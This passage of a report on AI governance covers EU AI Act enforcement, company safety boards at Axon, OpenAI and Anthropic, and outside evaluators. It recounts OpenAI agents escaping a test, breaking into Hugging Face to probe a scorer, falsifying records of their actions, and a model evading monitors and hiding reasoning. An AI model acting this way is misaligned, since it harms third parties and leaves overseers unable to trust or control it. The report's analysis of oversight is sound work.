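National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check whether products on sale meet EU rules, will do most of the enforcement. Governments had to designate these authorities by August 2025. Enforcement of some other parts of the Act, including the bans and transparency rules, began a year later. The Digital Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

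Article 70 of the Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and risks to health and safety. The list omits the psychology of supervision, which an inspector would need in order to judge whether a reviewer can realistically catch a system's errors.

Data protection authorities enforce Article 22, and OQ's case shows how slow this can be. She complained to the authority in Hesse in October 2018, and it rejected her complaint in June 2020. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, more than five years after she complained. By then, SCHUFA said it had erased the disputed score. The court did confirm that judges can fully review an authority's decision on a complaint, so they can correct its mistakes. If an authority took 20 months to decide a case under the AI Act, as Hesse's did with OQ's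 complaint, evidence could be lost, because a deployer that kept its logs for only the minimum six months could have deleted them long before the decision.

Inspectors will also need a way to tell good oversight from bad. They can easily check whether a system has a stop button or staff attended a course. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to showing whether oversight is effective. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS said standard measures of overseers' performance were urgently needed.

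In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the Commission reported difficulties that could jeopardise the application of key parts of the Act, and said that more guidance was in preparation. European standards bodies had not then finished the technical standards for high-risk systems. By late 2026 the Commission's online help desk offered the amended text with short summaries that have no legal force. In 2018 guidance on Article 22, data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", but Green observes that such guidance does not define what would be enough.

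A standard could fill this gap by requiring deployers to test whether their reviewers catch planted errors, re-examine the decisions reviewers override, and report the results. The postponement leaves time to try this in a few job centres or banks before the duty applies to all of them.

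## Boards that judge a system before it is used: Axon, West Midlands Police and OpenAI

Green and the European Data Protection Supervisor want institutions to examine a system before anyone relies on it, because staff often fail to catch its mistakes afterwards. Some companies and at least one British police force have set up boards to do this, but most of the boards can only give advice. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, but the public does not know whether it ever has.

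### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun gun, also sells body cameras and software to police forces. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board whose members included law professors, computer scientists, civil liberties advocates and people with police experience. The board heard about products during development and could publish its views, but Axon decided what to sell.

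The board had an early success in 2019, when it concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that use.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a small police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. The trial would have covered only situations in which the drone might spare an officer from firing a gun. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones for schools, a much wider use than the one the board had just rejected. Board members had pleaded with the company not to announce the plan.

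Within days Smith paused the project, and nine members, a large majority of the board, resigned. The public had also fiercely criticised the plan, so it is hard to tell how much the board contributed to the pause. Resigning in protest is the strongest action an adviser can take, but an adviser can do it only once. Axon lost the members most willing to oppose it and later created a new advisory council.

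The company's promise on face recognition did not last either. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing the technology on Axon's body cameras. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board, told the Associated Press he was concerned that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny.

Google announced an outside council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after thousands of employees protested against the choice of one member.

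### A police committee that publishes its advice

West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, has had a data ethics committee since 2019. The force and the region's elected police and crime commissioner created it to examine software that the force's data scientists propose to build. It can advise that a project go ahead, change or stop, or ask for more information, but the chief constable decides. Unlike Axon's board, the committee routinely publishes its minutes and the proposals it considers.

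One early proposal was a model to estimate which known offenders were likely to move on to more harmful crimes. The committee said in 2019 that the force had not explained well enough how officers would use the scores or how it would protect people's rights. The data scientists then provided more detail. An adviser without a veto can often get this kind of detail, since answering questions takes a force little effort.

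In 2020 the committee considered a more ambitious tool. The force was leading a national project, funded by the Home Office, to predict who would commit violence with a gun or knife within two years. The developers found a coding error in how they had defined the training data, and the corrected predictions were much less accurate than they had believed. *Wired*, which had read the committee's papers, reported that the members unanimously advised against continuing with the tool in that form. The team stopped work on that version before any officer had used it.

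That result is weaker evidence of the committee's influence than it might seem, because the force had little reason to defend a model that no longer worked, and the developers had found the error themselves. But the committee made them explain it to outsiders and put the explanation where a journalist could read it, whereas Australia's welfare department kept its legal doubts about Robodebt private for years. The committee's papers contain less about what officers do with a tool once it is in daily use.

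Reviewing projects does not catch every mistake that software introduces. In late 2025 West Midlands Police supported a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a match in Birmingham, and its evidence mentioned an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in January 2026 that the false match had come from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and he retired within days. A committee could have reviewed Copilot in advance without learning that it would give this false answer, so somebody preparing the evidence needed to check it.

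### How OpenAI's committee got a veto

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a nonprofit foundation that controls its business. The company's Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory group that included some of the people it was supposed to check. OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024 that the members included four directors, among them chief executive Sam Altman, and five of the company's technical leaders. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. This meant the heads of security and safety systems were helping to assess work they managed.

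The committee recommended, among other things, that it become independent of management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) announced that Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman left the committee. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before each major release, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed any concerns.

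OpenAI's leadership still makes the ordinary decisions. The company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets capability thresholds above which models need stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees the leadership's choices. A release can therefore go ahead with the leadership's approval unless the committee steps in.

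The committee's power became part of a legal settlement when OpenAI wanted to restructure. OpenAI had limited how much investors could earn since 2019, and it now proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. After a review of more than a year, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the plan, subject to conditions.

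The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out Delaware's conditions. The committee stays with the nonprofit and oversees safety and security in the development and release of models. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Suppose a model passes every test for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but testers notice that it often hides its own mistakes. Even if management decided that the framework allowed the release, the committee could still refuse it.

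Kolter mostly saw the conditions as confirming powers the committee already had. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he said the committee could "request delays" until the company took certain precautions. "Request" is a weaker word than the attorneys general used, though an interview is a poor guide to a legal power. The larger change is that OpenAI now has to answer to two state officials if it weakens the committee.

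### Three of the four members sat on both boards

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. But OpenAI's *Our structure* says that all the Foundation's directors at the time of the restructuring except Kolter would also serve on the company's board. Three of the committee's four members therefore had duties to both organisations. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance and lets the mission and commercial success advance together.

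Some of OpenAI's most persistent critics think the overlap weakens the Foundation's control. Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the restructuring whose organisers include a former employee. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the veto over releases but doubted that directors could keep their two roles apart. The power to dismiss the company's directors would mean little if the people who held it were loyal mainly to the company, and in practice they would have to dismiss each other or themselves.

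The attorneys general anticipated some of this. When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The rule also applies to committee members when they act in that role. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because it would raise the share price would breach that duty, but the breach would be hard to prove because the director could give a safety argument for the same vote.

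Kolter's separate position is the committee's best protection. He cannot join the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings, including those of its committees. He receives everything the directors regularly get, and any further information they get on safety and security. Altman no longer sits on the committee but remained a director of the Foundation, so the committee is more independent of management than the Foundation board it belongs to.

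Even the Foundation's own finances give it a reason to favour growth. The restructuring left it with a stake of about 26% in the company. That stake was then worth some $130 billion, so a 1% change in the company's value would change the value of the stake by $1.3 billion. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* warns that this could bias decisions about releases. Much of the money is meant for charity, but directors can still be tempted to take risks to raise it.

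The committee also depends on OpenAI for most of what it knows. Company leaders brief it on test results, and it regularly meets members of the safety and security teams. The Foundation has a right of access to the company's models, research and employees, so the committee should be able to question an engineer whose concern was not included in the briefing, but this takes time. If four part-time directors each gave the committee two days a month, they would have eight days in total, less than half of one full-time job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public safety report on a single model, runs to more than 70 pages, and the committee would also need to examine some of the evidence behind it.

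*Not For Private Gain* therefore asked OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter could hire people. Staff who worked only for the committee could repeat a few of the company's tests and look for results left out of the briefing. Without them, the committee's four well-qualified members can ask good questions about the briefing but have little chance of finding such omissions.

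### Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a different arrangement in 2023: a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. It appointed Jay Kreps, a technology executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

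Unlike OpenAI's committee, which can act on a release directly, Anthropic's trust cannot veto a particular model. If trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous one, they could try to persuade the board or replace the directors they had chosen. A new director would then need to learn the facts and win over colleagues, so the model might be in use long before the trust had any effect.

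Anthropic's trust is more independent than OpenAI's Foundation because its trustees do not sit on the company board they help choose. The Foundation also appoints company directors, but largely the same people sit on both boards. However, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. At OpenAI, the attorneys general must receive 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the Foundation's rights over the company. Combining Anthropic's separate trustees with OpenAI's veto over releases would probably be better than either arrangement.

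### Oversight of the July investigation

The committee's most clearly documented work in 2026 followed a July attack in which OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was investigating with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) carried the same statement from a spokesperson. OpenAI also said it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and their effects, and would go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

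These statements show that the committee had a role, and that management ran the investigation and imposed the restrictions. They do not show whether the committee changed anything. It might have demanded a tougher investigation or only listened to the briefings.

The committee also had reason to examine OpenAI's earlier decisions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI disclosed the alert in its technical report. Many of the key events took place later, in the week of July 7 to 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked outside researchers to analyse only that week of the incident,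 so their assignment did not cover the decision to let the test continue.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the reasons at length but never mentions the committee. Management deserves some credit for the costly pause. An independent committee might also have pressed for it, but outsiders cannot tell whether this one did.

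### Who cleared GPT-6 Astra?

The committee faced a harder decision with GPT-6 Astra than with earlier models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, described it as the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model, and the rollout began two days later.

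OpenAI's case rests on delays, restrictions and its own tests. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and at first it let only a group of testers use the most advanced hacking abilities. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried this in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

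But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Developers watch for bad intentions partly by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and Astra was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI noted that it found these problems mostly when it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall.

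The committee's additional power could matter here. OpenAI had decided that Astra met the framework's requirements, so management was free to release it. The committee could still have refused because the model was harder to monitor, or asked for another month of tests. A reasonable committee could also have allowed the release, given the other improvements and the limits on access. There is no public account of how the committee's members weighed these points.

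It is unclear what the committee formally did. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, but it does not confirm that the committee voted. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview mentions the committee, and both present the judgement as the company's own. The committee may have approved the release, attached conditions to it or merely raised no objection. The company has confirmed only that management judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model.

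The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that Alabama had opened an investigation into OpenAI the week before over the July incident, alleging a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". "Complete" is an overstatement, since the committee was receiving briefings, but Alabama could learn little from OpenAI's public statements about what those briefings had achieved. According to Сизов, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its safety practices.

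### A new member and a model held back

On September 9, six days after Astra's release, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems behave as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on the same problem, and advised the US government on testing advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) confirmed the appointment but said he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The Foundation's notice, which is the better authority on this point, says he will be only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

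The difference matters because the attorneys general had given the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board. Christiano became the second, alongside Kolter, about seven weeks before the deadline. If the earlier members have all stayed, two of the committee's five members now sit only on the Foundation's board, up from one of four, and the other three are still a majority. The Foundation has also appointed two banking chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

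Christiano will probably resist quick approvals. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he gives a subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to make the risk acceptable, and says he is joining because OpenAI could reduce it considerably.

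He knows how OpenAI trains models and can judge a technical briefing better than most directors, but he is less of an outsider because he worked there for years and helped develop one of its main training methods. He also remains a government adviser. The Foundation says that in that job he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all evaluations of models. This protects the government's work from a conflict of interest, but it also means the government loses his expertise in those areas.

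Less than three weeks after his appointment, OpenAI said it would hold back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont reports for the Associated Press that the company's researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also attributes the decision to OpenAI.

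On this evidence, management held the model back. Beaumont does not mention the committee, and the person who explained the decision works for the company. The committee may have been involved privately, and Christiano's arrival may have influenced the decision, but the dates alone do not prove either. Management had other reasons for caution. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Technology executives were also about to meet President Trump to discuss a voluntary safety accord.

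The decision shows that researchers' objections can stop a release at OpenAI without a public confrontation, which is good news about the company in September 2026. It is weaker evidence about the committee, which would face its real test if it opposed releasing a model that management wanted to release.

### Harm before a release

The most capable model in the July attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. Even if the committee had vetoed every release that year, the prototype would still have been in the test from which the models escaped.

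A model can be more dangerous during testing than after release. To find out how well a model can hack, OpenAI runs it without some of the safeguards it includes in customers' versions. The company says the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack.

The attorneys general let the committee oversee model development as well as releases, and require measures to reduce risks. This seems to let it order better isolation for a test or more training for staff. But the conditions name halting a release as the strongest such measure and do not expressly say that the committee can stop a training run. According to *Not For Private Gain*, OpenAI had not published a September 2024 board document that apparently describes the committee's powers more fully.

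Even with a clear power to stop training, the committee would be limited by how quickly it could act. A committee that met once a month would consider an alert an average of about 15 days after it arrived. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, an automated monitor pages staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Four or five part-time directors cannot make that decision for every test.

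Boards can decide in advance who makes a decision and on what terms. OpenAI's committee could require the company to prove that a testing environment is secure before putting a powerful model in it. It could give on-call staff authority to stop a test without asking anyone, and require a report whenever they let one continue after a serious alert. If the committee had required such a report in June, it could have asked why staff did not treat agents moving through the network as a reason to stop. Unannounced drills would show whether staff follow the rules, much as planted errors test the reviewers of individual decisions.

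OpenAI has already moved some checks earlier. It says that models must now pass an evaluation before employees may use them, and that it now applies stricter security to tests of Astra and of models built for cyber work. It also plans to revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training and release together. In 2024 OpenAI said that the committee would approve its framework for launching models, so the revision would be a good time for the committee to demand an explicit veto over dangerous training and tests.

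### What outsiders can verify

Anybody can check whether OpenAI has released a model, and the company publishes long reports on its tests. The report on Astra covers evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The public can therefore learn a lot about the model while knowing almost nothing about the committee that may make the final decision on it.

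Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Some confidentiality is sensible, since a discussion of how Astra breaks into a browser could help criminals, and employees may speak more freely in private. But OpenAI could still publish the date of each decision, the vote count and any conditions that were not sensitive. The West Midlands committee publishes its minutes, though it has no power to stop anything.

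Like a low override rate, a low number of vetoes would not show whether the committee is effective, because management may fix problems beforehand to avoid a veto. A record of how the company's plans changed after the committee saw them would be more informative. *Not For Private Gain* proposes that the attorneys general require written records, made at the time of each important decision, showing that the committee considered only the mission.

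Christiano asks the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI can cite the two-week pause and a model it did not release, and its critics the July attack. The committee has no comparable public record.

The attorneys general can find out more than the public can. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet with their offices twice a year, and senior company executives must be available at least once a quarter. If directors let a dangerous model go ahead for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could take them to court. Both attorneys general are elected, so voters are above them in the chain of guardians that Hurwicz described. But voters cannot judge how well the attorneys general supervise the committee without some account of what it does.

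## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI companies

OpenAI's committee publishes little about its work, so the public needs another way to learn how carefully the company handles its models. Outside evaluators test models or examine a company's safety practices, and may publish what they find. Auditors check whether a company has kept to a law, a standard or its own policy, though the two jobs overlap. In 2026 some of the largest AI companies let outsiders see far more than before, but they still chose the outsiders and could limit what those outsiders published.

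### Who noticed the July attack

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not supposed to have internet access. They got out of their test environment, found login details that others had exposed online, and used them to enter part of Hugging Face's systems. The following sequence comes from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

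| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 and July 5 | Monitoring tools alert OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in its tests |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 29 | OpenAI agrees to an outside investigation |
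| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, but when it announced the attack it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. Three days later, nine days after the attack had begun, OpenAI realised that its own model was responsible. An alert about its network had led OpenAI's staff to a store of stolen login details, some of which Hugging Face recognised.

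OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the tests. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging notes on an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had taken administrative control of a shared server. They shut the server down and restricted the agents' access, but the tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were.

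### Six days inside OpenAI

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Two of its staff investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that may act against their developers' wishes. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, or at most 18 days of work between them.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not test the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing it too.

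The investigation was planned to take two days, but without the return visits its report would have been less complete and, in places, wrong. At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, found by a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. To check that this set was complete, the team drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a stage of a project was an agent's name.

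METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to get the solutions to their test, but METR disagreed. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the tasks were also impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Better protection for the answers would therefore have left much of the problem unsolved. OpenAI might have found this itself, but its August report still described the agents as looking for solutions.

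The investigators also found that at least 96 agents, about 7% of those in the transcripts, had falsified parts of the record of what they had done. The detected cases were small trials, and the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

### What METR could not examine

The investigation covered seven questions that OpenAI had agreed to, including which models took part, what instructions they received and whether they hid their actions. It did not cover how training produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how the company handled the incident. METR says the agreed period began on June 26, not July 7 as Fortune reported. The earlier date made little difference, because nearly all of METR's data was from July 7 or later and OpenAI's response to the June alert was excluded either way.

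The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and to judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry can establish basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation established those facts reasonably well, but left the harder work of tracing causes and judging remedies to OpenAI.

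No one person could have read all 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, about 40 years of full-time work. The investigators used AI agents for most of the reading, with about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. They warn that they may not have caught all the agents' mistakes, and that the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack.

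METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the work. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR says it noted in the report any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

METR's investigators say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this influence, which shows that refusing a fee does not make an evaluator fully independent, since METR cannot do its work without access that only the companies can give.

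A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has. That federal agency investigates American air accidents without needing an airline's invitation, and it can compel evidence. The commenter suggested a law requiring AI companies to accept such investigations when an incident is severe enough. This would also address the worry in METR's footnote, since a company could not respond to a harsh report by keeping the investigators out next time.

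### What an evaluator needs

Evaluators used to see mainly finished models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that since GPT-4 the company has supported outside tests of early versions before release, covering scheming, autonomy, hacking and laboratory planning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release comes too late. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, as the July attack showed. Much of the danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm. In addition, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

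An evaluator needs several versions of a model, and ideally the ability to train it further. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the organisation that became METR as saying that it would need to experiment on the final version of GPT-4, and do some training of its own, to judge the model's dangerous abilities reliably. The post describes the early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and asks for formal commitments on access.

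Outside evaluators need a company's internal records as much as they need access to its models. They can test whether a model is able to escape from its environment, but they can learn only from incident logs and interviews whether staff noticed its last attempt. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in those months in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

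Evaluators also need time and the right specialists. A biologist can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and a security engineer can judge whether an agent could evade a monitor, but few people can do both. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one researcher from METR and one from Redwood studied OpenAI's internal code and documents for three weeks, from July 21 to August 11. They found several weaknesses in its system for monitoring agents, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

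The evaluators' 61-page report went to OpenAI. The public got a broad summary in October, more than two months after the work ended, and the evaluators could not independently say what OpenAI had removed from it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of an unrepaired weakness could help an agent or a rival. But an evaluator that isn't free to publish can warn only people who are already under pressure to go ahead, much like the lawyers who advised against Robodebt.

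### METR and the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science department. The government funds it, hires its staff and sets its priorities. METR is a small nonprofit that depends on donations and chooses its own leaders and research. But it accepts free computing from the companies it evaluates. The computing for one investigation was worth $400,000, more than METR could easily have found elsewhere.

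Unlike a charity, a government institute does not need a company's goodwill to survive, and it can work with the intelligence services on subjects that a private group could not handle. But ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain can influence the institute's priorities, but not METR's. Neither organisation can legally force an American developer to hand over a model, so both rely on agreements that the developer is free to refuse.

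The institute's work and METR's overlap only partly. OpenAI cites tests by the institute showing that GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, multi-step hacking operations. METR's July investigation explained why particular agents had carried out such an operation. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know both its capabilities and how it tends to behave.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

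On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, who would work inside it with access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, said the company had begun to give a METR team such access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

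Anthropic cannot block METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than METR's terms at OpenAI in the summer. They seem to have required some negotiation, since Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish.

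Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators three levels of access, and only METR is at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at this level and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. A company that can give evaluators more access may unintentionally teach them which kinds of review it rewards.

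OpenAI announced agreements on November 16 with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Each assessor gets what OpenAI considers necessary for a particular task, rather than an employee's access and the freedom to decide where to look.

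Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation requirement protects employees from misquotation, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over evidence that records rarely contain, such as an engineer's account of a warning that managers ignored.

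METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and help them fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as independent oversight.

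At the end of November, Anthropic had one team in place with broad access, and OpenAI had signed four narrower agreements whose main results were still to come. Apollo's four months would run until mid-March 2027 if they began when OpenAI announced them. On October 20, according to its list of posts, METR published a review of a section of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had been reviewing such reports before it received desks.

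The companies entered all these arrangements voluntarily. OpenAI can end Apollo's access by not renewing it after four months, and no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. UA.News reports that Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic, however, those banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners.

### Can six people follow a whole laboratory?

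Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objects to the comparison for a different reason. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up.

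Six full-time evaluators together have about 1,300 working days a year, enough for some 70 investigations as short as METR's in July. This suggests that incidents alone would not overwhelm them. A fuller inquiry that occupied all six for two months would take about 240 working days, so five a year would fill nearly all their time. METR's team is also supposed to assess risks before anything goes wrong. Krell is probably right that much will go unread, and the team may do best to review randomly chosen records instead of trying to follow everything.

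More evaluators would help, but they are hard to find. Most people who understand these models well enough to evaluate them work for the companies that build them, often for far more than a nonprofit can pay. Reuters also reports that the companies fear evaluators could take secrets to a rival, which gives the companies a reason to keep evaluation teams small.

### What the law would require

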